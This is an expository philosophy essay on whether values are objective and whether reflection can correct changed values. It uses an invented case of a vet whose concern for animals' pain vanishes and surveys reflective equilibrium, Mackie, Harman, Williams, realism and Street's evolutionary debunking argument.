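# Whether values are objective, and whether changed values can be corrected by reflection

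## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they make moral judgements, whether those judgements can be true, and what would make them true if they can. One of its problems is how people could discover and correct mistakes in their values. Someone with a false belief about the world can usually find out that it is false. Values also change, through upbringing, argument, illness, grief or habit, but it is much less clear what it would mean to find out that a value is mistaken. Here, a person's values are what she cares about for its own sake and her judgements about what is good, right or worth wanting. They do not include money that she wants only for what it buys.

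According to an old objection, nobody can discover such an error by thinking. Stating the objection in full requires two more terms. Reflection is thinking about one's own values by getting informed, imagining cases, testing the values for consistency and revising them. An external check on a state of mind is something independent of that state that the person can consult to find out whether the state is mistaken.

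1. Correcting a mistaken state of mind requires an external check on it.
2. For factual beliefs, the world supplies such a check.
3. For values, nothing supplies one.
4. Reflection works with the values that the agent has now.
5. So reflection cannot correct values that have changed. It can only make the agent's present values coherent.

Premises (1) and (3) alone entail that nothing, including reflection, can correct a value. Premise (2) explains why the same reasoning does not rule out correcting factual beliefs. Premise (4) rules out the obvious reply that reflection might itself be the missing check. Resisting the conclusion therefore requires rejecting (1) or (3), or showing that (4) does not have the consequence it seems to have.

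### Mara

The following invented case comes up again later. Mara, a vet, wakes one morning changed in two ways. She now believes that the safe dose of a certain sedative for cats is five times what it really is, and she no longer cares about animals' pain, though she still knows that a dog with a broken leg suffers.

Mara's beliefs about suffering are intact, which matters because some apparent changes of value are really changes of belief. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of an essay series on value change, imagines someone who likes chocolates and thinks that there are some in a yellow box. He values having the box at hand until he learns that it is empty, but what he cares about for its own sake stays the same. If Mara had lost interest in animals' pain because she had come to believe that animals feel none, she could correct her mistake by reading a physiology textbook, and the objection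 would not apply.

She can easily correct her mistake about the dose by opening a formulary, asking a colleague, or noticing how her patients respond. Each check relies on other beliefs of hers, for instance that the formulary is reliable and that she has read it properly, so it isn't entirely independent of her mind. But the printed figure would be the same whatever she believed about the dose, and a check needs only that to count as "external". Her indifference is harder to correct. Nothing in the formulary settles whether to care about a dog's pain, and if she asks herself whether it matters, she has to answer from the concerns she has left.

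Whether reflection can reveal a changed value depends largely on how much else has changed. In an isolated alteration, one value changes and the agent's other values, feelings and memories stay as they were. Mara still thinks of herself as a kind person, still winces when a neighbour kicks his dog, and remembers the nights she sat up with sick animals and why she did it. If she reflects, she will find a conflict. In a thorough alteration, everything in her that would count against the change has changed as well, so she will find no conflict when she reflects. She no longer winces, she thinks the nights with sick animals were sentimental, and she holds, with an argument to back it, that only human suffering matters.

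The isolated version already gives some reason to doubt premise (3). Mara's memories and other values do not depend on the concern she lost, much as the formulary does not depend on her belief about the dose, so they seem able to serve as a check. A defender of the objection can answer that a conflict shows only that Mara must change something. She can look up the dose in the formulary, but she cannot tell from her wince at the neighbour whether to recover her old concern or get over the wince.

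### Kinds of value change

Most changes of value are less strange than Mara's. Ammann distinguishes three kinds. In value replacement, a new value replaces an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, eats meat, then changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In value development, a person gains a value without giving one up, as when Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion too. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more nuanced. Clara once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, but now also considers deceptive behaviour dishonest even when it involves no false statement.

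Ammann argues that a genuine change of value must show in the person's practical reasoning and behaviour, and that it must be a change that could have turned out differently. Clara might have refined her idea of honesty by deciding that white lies are acceptable, or by asking whether an honest act comes from virtue or from duty. If only one outcome had been possible, a better description would be that she was unfolding a value she already held in latent form.

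The second condition extends the objection to ordinary lives. If Clara's honesty could have developed in several directions, and she would have found each one reasonable after developing that way, then the fact that she finds her present view reasonable is weak evidence that it is right. Mara's change fits the typology a little awkwardly, since Ammann defines all three kinds of change by what a person takes on or elaborates, and Mara has only lost something. It counts as replacement if indifference to pain is itself a stance towards pain, which seems the natural reading for someone who decides several times a day whether to take painkillers.

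### Three senses of "correction"

"Correct" in the conclusion of the argument can mean at least three things, and the argument is not equally good for all of them.

Restoration is getting back the values one had before a change. If correction means restoration, premise (3) is false. Mara's present values do not alter the fact of what she valued last month, and she can consult her diary, her case notes and her colleagues to find out what it was. But these sources cannot give her a motive for going back. After a thorough alteration, she may read the diary as the record of a weakness she is glad to have lost.

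Correction to coherence means removing conflicts among one's current values and beliefs. The argument's conclusion includes the concession that reflection can do this, so there is nothing to dispute here.

Correction to truth is arriving at the right values, whatever one held before. This is the sense in which the objection is serious, and Mara's case shows how much it can differ from the other two. Suppose that animals' pain does matter. In the isolated version, Mara could settle her inner conflict by training herself not to wince, which would make her more coherent but no closer to her old self and further from the truth. Now suppose also that the old Mara cared about mammals but never thought about fish. Restoration would bring back that blind spot, whereas if she rebuilt her concern from the beginning, she might come to include fish and so reach the truth without being restored. Restoration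 can also reduce coherence. If the old Mara ate meat and felt uneasy about it, the change removed that conflict, and undoing the change would bring it back.

Some anti-realists deny that truth and coherence are ultimately distinct. They hold that the right values for a person just are the ones she would reach by making her outlook coherent under suitable conditions. That is a substantive position that needs an argument, so it should not be part of the definitions.

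### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of how reflection proceeds is the method of reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described how people adjust rules of inference and particular inferences to each other. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), named the idea and applied it to ethics. A person begins with judgements about cases and looks for general principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure. She has reached reflective equilibrium when neither needs further change.

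The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls admitted only "considered" judgements to the process. People make these when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly, which means they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The altered Mara can meet these conditions. She is calm, knows a great deal about animals, and need not gain anything from judging that the dog's pain doesn't matter. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. If all that survives of Mara's old concern is a faint unease, she could discard the only evidence against the change. Joseph Raz objected to the confidence test on similar grounds. He argued that a judgement held with little confidence is likely to be given up during reflection, but that this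 is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality, and who might have found principled support for it if it had not been excluded at the start.

How much the method can change a person's judgements depends on which version she follows. Narrow reflective equilibrium fits principles to her initial judgements and allows only minor changes to them. It would give Mara a consistent statement of her indifference. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls endorsed, requires a person to consider every principle she might plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from ethics and the sciences. Every judgement is then open to revision, and Michael DePaul has argued that the process may end in something like a conversion. Mara would have to consider arguments that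 species is a poor reason for discounting pain, and perhaps psychological research on people who suddenly lose their concerns.

Norman Daniels added a requirement that bears on premise (4). He held that background theories add support to a principle only if they rest on judgements other than the ones that already support it. This makes part of reflection partly independent of what is being tested. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the method in general, principles and theories affect the outcome only if the deliberator's own judgements come to agree with them. Even a good argument therefore has no effect on Mara's equilibrium if it does not persuade her.

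This is why critics have said that the result might be a coherent fiction. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in her moral beliefs corresponds to their credibility. Defenders reply, fairly, that a view that has survived wide reflection has more in its favour than one that has not, but this does not show that the view is true. T. M. Scanlon, a defender, accepts that someone can conduct the search conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" and said that it does not presuppose objective moral truths, while David Brink combines it with moral realism and takes it to yield evidence of such truths. The method is therefore neutral on whether such truths exist, and it cannot refute the objection on its own. Rawls also conceded that even one person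 may have no unique equilibrium, a possibility that formal models of the method have since made more precise.

### Objectivity and the metaethical positions

Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is an objective truth that values could be corrected to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, so its composition is an objective fact. Its value of $1,000 is not objective in this way, because it would be worth more if everyone thought it was.

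A claim is objective in this sense if its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes *towards the matter in question*. The qualification matters because the moral status of an act nearly always depends on somebody's mind, if only on the pain the act causes. For example, a dog's pain is a mental state, but the claim that Mara ought to relieve it is objective if its truth does not depend on what she or anyone else thinks or wants about relieving it.

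Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, starts from a broader notion, on which a judgement is subjective if its truth depends on a point of view. For example, whether the salt is to the right or left of the pepper depends on which side of the table a diner is sitting. This point of view is a position in space, so a judgement can be subjective without depending on minds. Moral realists and anti-realists mostly argue about the narrower case in which the point of view consists of attitudes. Dasgupta's discussion helps with that case too, because it brings out that a point of view can belong to an individual, a culture, human beings as such, or any creature capable of having one. A standard may therefore be independent of Mara's attitudes but still depend on somebody else's.

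Anti-realism therefore does not establish premise (3). The price of a diamond depends on people's attitudes, yet Mara can be wrong about it and can look it up. Realism does not refute the premise either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, realism does not guarantee that anyone has access to the moral facts, and facts that do not depend on what people think are exactly the ones everybody can be mistaken about. An external check has to be independent of the state under test, and the agent has to be able to consult it. Realism provides the independence, but realists have to argue separately for the access.

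From here on, "moral realism" means the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, for instance about needs and interests, while non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are not among the facts the sciences study.

Different groups of anti-realists agree on little except that realism is false. Error theorists think that moral judgements are meant to be true but never are, much as atheists think of claims about God. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. A. J. Ayer proposed an early, blunter view of this kind, on which "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Other anti-realists accept that there are moral truths but think these depend on attitudes. Idealising subjectivists hold that the attitudes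 an agent would have after some idealised process of reflection determine what is valuable for her. Constructivists hold that the correct values are those that follow from the standpoint of an agent who already values something. Relativism is a separate matter, because a person could believe both that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact.

These positions answer the numbered argument in different places.

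| Position | Premise denied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | (3) | There are independent moral facts, and reflection can discover them. |
| Naturalist realism | (3) | Needs and interests are a check, and experience gives feedback on them. |
| Idealising subjectivism | (3) | An agent's present attitudes can fall short of those of her better-informed self. |
| Constructivism | (1) | The standpoint of valuing contains its own standard of correctness. |
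| Expressivism | (1) | To call a value mistaken is to judge it by other values, with no need to step outside them all. |
| Error theory | None | No moral claim is true, so there are no right values for reflection to reach. |

People in several of these camps can also grant (4) but dispute what follows from it. If reflection brought people to the same values wherever they began, its end point would not depend on the value that had changed, and reflection would then be the kind of check that (3) rules out. Convergence, meaning that agents with different starting values arrive at the same ones, is therefore a crux for both realists and anti-realists.

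### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the latest PhilPapers Survey, which they ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly faculty members in six English-speaking countries but also philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of those who answered the question on moral realism (1,719 people, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*), 62.1% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

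A more specific question offered five positions. Of the 1,024 respondents, 31.6% chose naturalist realism, 26.6% non-naturalism, 20.8% constructivism, 10.6% expressivism and 5.3% error theory. These shares overlap because respondents could choose more than one position. Counting only answers that chose a single position, the two realist options total about 52% of respondents and the other three about 30%. Idealising subjectivism was not on the list, so its supporters had to choose a similar view or write in their own.

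The figures cover only the philosophers who chose to respond, from a largely analytic, English-publishing population. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer them as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The two questions also address only half of what premise (3) denies. A respondent who chose "moral realism" has said that there are moral facts independent of her attitudes, but not whether someone in Mara's position could discover them.

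## The case that values have no external check

Four arguments support premise (3), the claim that values have no external check. Followers of David Hume argue that wanting or caring is not the kind of state that facts could show to be mistaken. J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values to be mistaken about. Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts play no part in explaining what people observe. Bernard Williams argued that people could come to agree about values without having discovered anything.

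### Direction of fit

Hume held that a desire, unlike a belief, represents nothing, so it cannot be inaccurate. His modern followers say that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit": a belief should fit the world, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the contrast with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match them, he has shopped badly and nothing is wrong with the list.

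Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in how the two states behave. His formulation, which Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote and criticise, concerns what happens when a person has a perception with the content that not-p:

- A belief that p tends to disappear.
- A desire that p tends to persist, and disposes the person to bring it about that p.

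If Mara, before her change, had believed that a dog was free of pain and then seen it whimper and guard its leg, she would have given up the belief. If she had wanted the dog to be free of pain, the same sight would have left her desire in place, and she would have gone to get a painkiller. She would have learned that her desire was not yet satisfied, but not whether it was right. If no perception can show that a desire is mistaken, then presumably none can show that a person is mistaken in lacking one, and since her change Mara has lacked this one.

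Sobel and Copp think that Smith's account fails as a definition. The perception can't be a belief that not-p, because Smith is trying to explain what beliefs are. But if it is only an appearance, people often keep their beliefs despite it. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road and still believes that the road is dry. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Some desires, on the other hand, do give way, as when Sue stops wanting the 49ers to win whenever the team does badly. Requiring that the person take the appearance as evidence doesn't help, because taking something as evidence already involves a belief. Sobel and Copp find the same difficulty in normative versions of the account, on which a belief *ought* to give way to certain perceptions.

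Much of the contrast between beliefs and desires survives these criticisms. Sobel and Copp accept that norms of evidence govern beliefs and norms of practical reason govern desires. Sue doesn't learn from a defeat that she was wrong to want a win, so her desire isn't corrected. Jim's belief is a bigger problem for the objection. If a belief can be true even though no perception could dislodge it, then a value judgement that no perception could dislodge might also be true or false.

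Values here include such judgements as well as desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that someone who believes racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. Her opposition to racism can therefore combine a belief, which should fit the world, with a desire, which the world should fit. The argument from direction of fit applies only to the desire.

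The argument may not be conclusive even for desires. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that truth keeps beliefs from being arbitrary, but that it isn't obvious what could do the same for desires for things we want for their own sake. Two people can each have a general, coherent and unified set of desires and still want very different things. He also discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a desire for something is correct if that thing is desirable. If she is right, the old Mara's desire for the dog's relief was correct provided the relief is desirable. The question would then be whether anything independent of our judgements about what is desirable makes them right or wrong.

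### Revising beliefs and revising value judgements

Ortiz-Millán (2006), in *Changes of Mind*, argues that truth is not the standard for values, because people revise value judgements and beliefs in different ways. He compares two people in doubt. Chris, who works for the CIA, has long believed that his subordinate Derek is innocent of treason, and then accepts a report that incriminates him. Once Chris notices the contradiction, he should suspend judgement, estimate how probable each hypothesis is, and inquire until he can discard the false one. The other person is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose during the German occupation of France between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who has no other consolation. Whichever duty he acts on, he still has the other, and he may appropriately feel guilty about neglecting it, whereas nobody need feel guilty about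 dropping a false belief. Following the philosopher Isaac Levi, Ortiz-Millán adds that the student cannot assign probabilities to his options. Each ranking of them is permissible, and perhaps so is a compromise he has not yet thought of. The student's inquiry aims at a well-justified decision, while Chris's aims at the truth.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A realist can say that the student has both duties, so both judgements are true, and that he feels guilty because he has failed in one of them. The student is unsure which duty matters more, and he could be wrong about that. People also say that they are fairly sure, but not certain, that eating meat is wrong. Ortiz-Millán rules out probabilities on the ground that value judgements lack truth-values, but that is the point in dispute.

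Some further evidence suggests that moral judgements are unusual beliefs, if they are beliefs at all. Suikkanen (2013), in *Moral Error Theory and the Belief Problem*, observes that someone who believes it is raining drops the belief on seeing the sun shine. Yet some error theorists report that they have kept their moral beliefs, even though they think they have sufficient evidence against all of them. Others report giving theirs up, and Suikkanen warns against drawing general conclusions from so few reports of uncertain reliability.

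In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss how people can question their beliefs and values. For beliefs, Hanson lists checking for consistency with other beliefs and with evidence, and comparing with people who have similar evidence. For values, he suggests comparing one's choices across similar cases, working out overlooked consequences, seeking new experiences, and spending time with people who care about other things.

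Callard replies that doubting something means asking whether it is true. On her account, a person who values something believes it is valuable, is motivated towards it, and is prone to feelings such as loss or jealousy, but can doubt only the belief. Checking values for consistency helps only a little more. If her love of buying dresses conflicts with her wish for space in the bedroom, the conflict doesn't determine which she should give up. She will decide by whatever she values more deeply, so changes of this kind stay shallow.

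Callard thinks people change their values more deeply by addition. Someone who suspects that a thing matters more than she has appreciated can try to appreciate it more fully. After an isolated alteration, Mara could start from her wince. But people can cultivate a taste for almost anything, and Callard describes the aim as making one's values represent more accurately what is valuable, which presupposes that there is something for them to represent.

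### Mackie on relativity and queerness

Mackie's *Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) denies that there are objective values. His argument from relativity begins with the variation in moral codes between societies. He did not rest the argument on disagreement alone, because scientists disagree too, but he thought that scientific disagreement usually comes from inadequate evidence and that moral disagreement has a different source. In a passage reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2019), he says that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and that this is mainly the direction of influence. If ways of life explain moral codes, we need not suppose that the codes record perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values.

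One reply is that the objective values might be a few general principles that every society recognises, and that these lead to different rules in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people often condemn an act because of an immediate response to it, without applying any such principle.

A better reply is that the social origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. In *Facts on the Ground*, Appiah (2007) describes his Asante relatives in Ghana, most of whom believe in witchcraft, and people in Manhattan who believe in viruses. Both groups rely mostly on what others have taught them, yet there is a fact about what makes people ill. *The Queerness of Objective Values*, a 2018 Uppsala dissertation, concludes that the argument from relativity fails and suggests that only queerness seriously threatens realism. That seems right about whether objective values exist, but relativity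 still affects how well we can know them. If upbringing can make almost anything seem obvious, then something seeming obvious to Mara is weak evidence that it is true.

The argument from queerness concerns what objective values would be like and how anyone could know about them. Mackie, quoted in a Harvard University (2018) handout, says an objectively wrong act would have "not-to-be-doneness somehow built into it". The dog's pain would place a requirement on Mara whatever she wanted, and Mackie thought that nothing else in the universe resembles such a requirement. People would need a special faculty, unlike their ordinary ways of knowing, to detect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, the point about knowledge depends on the point about what values would be like, since only strange properties would require a strange faculty. The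 point about knowledge matters more for premise (3), though, because an agent must be able to consult an external check.

Realists can deny that morality involves such demands, or accept that it does and deny that they are strange. David Lewis thought the first choice was partly a matter of temperament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that strictly speaking, nothing deserves the name "value", but loosely speaking, something comes close enough. The looser usage makes knowledge easier to come by. But if "wrong" means something like "harmful to creatures with needs", Mara can find out that leaving the dog untreated is wrong and still ask why she should care.

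Mackie also discusses R. M. Hare's thought experiment about two worlds, one with objective values built into its fabric and one in which those values have been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things in the same way, so Hare concluded that there was no real difference between them. Mackie replied that something validates part of people's concern in the first world but not in the second. But if the values could vanish without anyone noticing, nobody was consulting them, so they could not have served as a check.

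### Harman's two observations

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman develops a similar thought by comparing two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks a proton has gone by. Someone else turns a corner, sees hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and thinks this is wrong. According to Pomona College course notes, Harman grants that both observers rely on background theories, one about atoms and cloud chambers, the other about animals, pain and morality.

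He thinks the two observations differ in what explains them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), the best explanation of the thought of the person watching the hoodlums is that she already believes cruelty to animals is wrong. Whether it really is wrong adds nothing to that explanation. A handout from Harvard University (2022) calls this kind of evidence abductive, meaning that an observation supports a claim if and only if the claim belongs to the best explanation of that observation. By that definition, the physicist has evidence of a proton, but the person watching the hoodlums has no evidence of wrongness.

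If Harman is right, premise (3) could be true even if there were objective moral facts. Mara's altered psychology would explain her indifference to the cat equally well whether or not its pain mattered. Evolutionary debunking arguments follow a similar pattern, with natural selection explaining people's moral beliefs.

Nicholas Sturgeon denied that the two cases differ. He proposed testing whether a fact helps to explain a belief by asking whether the person would still have held the belief without that fact. Without the proton there would have been no trail, and the physicist would not have thought that a proton had gone by. Whether an act is wrong depends on its other features, so for the hoodlums' act not to have been wrong, it would have had to be a different act. They might have been feeding the cat, for example, and nobody would have thought that wrong. The wrongness therefore passes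 the same test as the proton. Sturgeon also pointed out that people often explain behaviour by moral character, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was depraved.

A defender of Harman can argue that if the act had lacked only its wrongness and kept every other feature, the observer would have had the same thought. Sturgeon answered that this supposes our moral theory is badly mistaken. If our physical theory were badly mistaken, the physicist too would still see "protons" in vapour trails.

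This is a fair answer to the charge that moral facts explain nothing, but it does not help Mara. Her values have been thoroughly altered, and she now believes that only human suffering matters. She can reason that burning the cat would have been wrong only if it had hurt a human being, and that she would then have thought it wrong. By her own standards, her judgements follow the moral facts perfectly. Anyone who applies Sturgeon's test has to use a moral theory to say how the act would have differed, so the test cannot show that the theory is mistaken.

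### Williams on convergence

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that science and ethics differ in what would explain agreement. He allowed that scientists may fail to agree and that people may come to share an ethical outlook. But in science, he argued, we can coherently hope that inquirers will converge on an answer because it represents how things are. He saw no such hope in ethics, at least at a high level of generality. If people did converge, something else would explain it, such as the spread of one culture or circumstances they all shared.

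Even if reflection led everyone to the same values, their agreement would not show that those values were right, so it may not be an external check. Mara, like everyone else, might come to care about animals after reflecting for long enough. But if people came to care because of the human temperament, creatures with a different temperament might converge on something else. Whether people converge at all is a separate and partly empirical question.

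Williams did accept that people can have ethical knowledge of a more local kind. Concepts such as cruelty and cowardice both describe and evaluate, and people who share them can apply them correctly or incorrectly. But he also thought that reflection can lead people to abandon such concepts and so lose the knowledge that came with them. The altered Mara might agree that "cruel" is the usual word for burning a cat but no longer use it as a criticism.

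David Wiggins replied that an explanation of why people agree can support their belief without mentioning causal contact with the facts. People agree that seven plus five is twelve because, once they understand the question, there is nothing else for them to think. He suggested that the same is true of some moral claims, such as that slavery is unjust. But in Mara's case there does seem to be something else for her to think, and after a thorough alteration she has an argument for it.

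### The parity reply

Wiggins's comparison with arithmetic is one version of the more general parity reply, that values are no worse off than many things people confidently claim to know.

Nobody can check perception without relying on perception. Someone who distrusts her eyes can look again, touch the object or ask a friend, but each time she uses her senses. To check her memory against a diary, she has to remember what the words in it mean. Induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, has worked well so far, but that is a reason to expect it to keep working only if induction is reliable.

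The parity reply turns on what counts as an external check. If the check must not rely on *any* state of the kind under test, factual beliefs have no such check either. Premise (2) is then false, and premise (1) would imply that nobody can correct any belief. If the check only has to be independent of the *particular* state under test, factual beliefs have one, but values may have one too, because a person can hold some values steady while she questions another. Hanson makes this point to Callard, who objects that foundationalists such as Descartes sought a belief that nobody could doubt, and that there is no comparable project for values. Her objection would matter more if Descartes had clearly succeeded. Premise (1) uses the second sense, so the objector has to show that a person's other values are less useful as checks than her other beliefs.

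Appiah uses witchcraft to show that testing a belief depends heavily on other beliefs. He imagines arguing with an Asante woman, Akosua, whose aunt fell ill and recovered after the family slaughtered a sheep. A visitor who denies witchcraft would have to explain both the illness and the recovery, and probably couldn't. If people whom witches hated fell ill more often, the visitor would attribute it to stress, so he has little ground to object when Akosua explains away his evidence. Appiah cites the physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that many theories will always fit the data equally well. The data depend on theory too. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, he assumed that telescopes work as well in space as on Earth.

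Appiah nevertheless thinks that science gives people a better account of the world. Modern meteorologists predict the weather better than the best traditional forecasters in Asante, and medical researchers have produced tests and drugs for HIV. He credits this to institutions that let ordinary people develop and test ideas, not to individuals being better at reasoning. The comparison is of limited use for values, because a traditional forecaster and a meteorologist can both see whether it rained, but it is much harder to name a test that two people with opposed values would both accept.

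Mathematics may be a closer parallel, since numbers cause nothing, yet people find mistakes in proofs. Norms of evidence are similar, since no instrument can detect that a large sample is better evidence than a small one. It is therefore too strict to require that whatever corrects a judgement act causally on the person making it. Harman answered that observations indirectly support mathematics because physicists need it to explain them, whereas nobody needs moral principles to explain observations. It is harder to defend norms of evidence this way, because anyone who claims that observations support them is already relying on them.

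Norms of evidence also resemble the demands that Mackie found so strange. The formulary gives Mara a reason to revise her belief about the dose whether or not she wants to. Someone who rejects all demands that are independent of what people want seems bound to reject this one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who ties reasons for *action* to desires is not obviously committed to doing the same for reasons for *belief*. Michael Huemer, whose view *Ethics and Perception* discusses, goes further than most in thinking that a realist about ethical intuition is no worse placed to answer the sceptic than a realist about sense perception. Comparisons like these remove one reason for thinking that values could not have a check. To show that they do have one, a realist would still have to say what can check values in the way that a proof or a repeated measurement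 checks other beliefs.

### Testing the reply on Mara

Suppose Mara gives a cat what she believes is a safe dose of a sedative and expects it to wake within the hour, but it dies. Her false belief about the dose doesn't stop her from seeing that the cat is dead and that her expectation was wrong. As Duhem would have predicted, she can keep the belief by blaming a contaminated vial or the cat's weak heart. But she can test those explanations too, by sending the vial to a laboratory or examining the heart, and if more cats die she will probably look up the dose.

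By contrast, her indifference to a dog's pain is not a prediction, so no event can prove it false. Her judgement that the pain doesn't matter leads to predictions only when she combines it with other beliefs. For instance, she may expect to enjoy her work as much as before and to keep her clients. If the work bores her and the clients leave, she learns that her indifference has lost her things she still wants. She could try to recover her concern, but she could also learn to fake it or find another job, and the failed predictions don't determine which she should do.

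Mara's wince comes closer to an external check. After an isolated alteration, she may believe that she has stopped caring about animals altogether and expect to feel nothing when her neighbour kicks his dog. When she winces, she discovers that she was wrong about herself. This is an ordinary factual correction, and it does not establish that the surviving concern is right. A naturalist realist might add that the dog's yelp is feedback too, because it carries information about the dog's needs. Mara hears the yelp and knows what it means. But although she treats the dead cat as a sign of her own mistake, she has no concern that would lead her to treat the yelp the same way.

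An extensive enough alteration could leave Mara unable to correct either mistake. If it changed her senses, memory and reasoning so that dead cats looked asleep to her and her colleagues' warnings sounded like praise, she could not correct her belief about the dose. But it would have to change a great deal, because so many of her ordinary expectations depend on whether a cat wakes up. To hide the loss of her concern, an alteration would only have to change the feelings, memories and judgements that once made animals' pain matter to her, and it could leave her an excellent judge of how much pain a dog is in.

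## Non-naturalist realism: reflection as discovery

Non-naturalist realists deny premise (3). They think there are moral truths for reflection to discover, and that these hold whatever anyone wants. Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind, and Russ Shafer-Landau does too. Enoch (2010) defends a version he calls "robust realism" in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. If they are right, and if animals' pain matters, Mara is mistaken to be indifferent to it, even if she never finds out or everyone she knows comes to agree with her.

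Parfit supported the view by imagining a man who cares about his future pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much and has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. Most people feel sure that he has a reason to avoid the agony, even if none of his present desires gives him one, and Parfit concluded that some reasons do not come from desires. An anti-realist can reply that such a man is hard to imagine clearly, and that people who feel sure about him may be picturing someone more like themselves. But the case shows why the view is attractive. Like this man, Mara knows the relevant facts about pain and lacks only the concern.

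Shafer-Landau uses "stance-independence" to mean the independence from attitudes that defines realism. According to Horn's *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, this includes independence from the attitudes people would have after ideal reflection, so Mara could reflect perfectly, remain indifferent, and still be wrong. Sarah McGrath has argued that realists also don't have to expect that everyone would come to agree.

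### How reflection is supposed to reach moral truths

Most non-naturalists hold that moral facts cause nothing, so nobody can detect them as a physicist detects a proton. Their usual account of moral knowledge starts with intuitions, which are judgements that seem true to a person when she considers them and that she does not infer from anything else. W. D. Ross thought that the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a science. Shafer-Landau holds that some moral principles are self-evident, so that anyone who properly understands them is justified in believing them. One of his examples is that it is wrong to take pleasure in another's pain. A self-evident principle need not be obvious, and people may not believe it if they are distracted or have not understood it.

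The next step is to systematise the intuitions, usually by seeking reflective equilibrium. Suppose the old Mara thinks it wrong to leave a dog in pain, and equally wrong to leave a baby in pain although it cannot ask for help. She looks for a principle that explains both judgements and settles on "pain matters whoever feels it". She then notices that this principle covers fish, which she had never thought about. If her intuitions were good evidence, she has learned something new about morality by thinking, which realists take to be the normal way to make moral discoveries.

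Rawls, who called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology", did not design it to discover moral truths. According to McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, he explicitly set aside the search for a correct theory of right and wrong. Someone who only wants to describe an outlook can ignore whether bias or self-interest produced it. Such influences matter to realists because they want to infer what is true from the outlook, so they need a reason to think that the two are connected.

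There might be no such connection even if there are moral truths. Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, distinguishes two ways of failing to know something. In one example, Amy is well placed to know about God, but God does not exist. In the other, Gary wants to know how many blades of grass there will be in Central Park at noon tomorrow. There will be an exact number, but he cannot finish counting in time, and the grass blows about while he counts. Error theorists think everyone is in Amy's position with respect to morality. Scarfone thinks that if there are moral truths, everyone is in Gary's. Gary may even be better off than Mara, because he could practise on a small lawn and have someone else check his total. It is hard to say how anyone could do the equivalent for a moral intuition.

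### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has influenced people's values so much that realists cannot explain the connection they need between people's value judgements and the truth about value. She begins with some very common judgements: that people have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to return a favour. People could conceivably have held the opposite judgements, for instance that one should harm those who help, but creatures who acted on such judgements would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to treat another's help as calling for help in return.

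Street argues that selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than on complete moral judgements. On her account, these tendencies then influenced the judgements people make once they can reflect, though people can also resist them. But if humans had evolved more like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would presumably have looked very different. Street acknowledges that the details of the evolutionary story are speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on its outline being right.

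Realists must then say whether the pressures of selection had anything to do with the moral truth.

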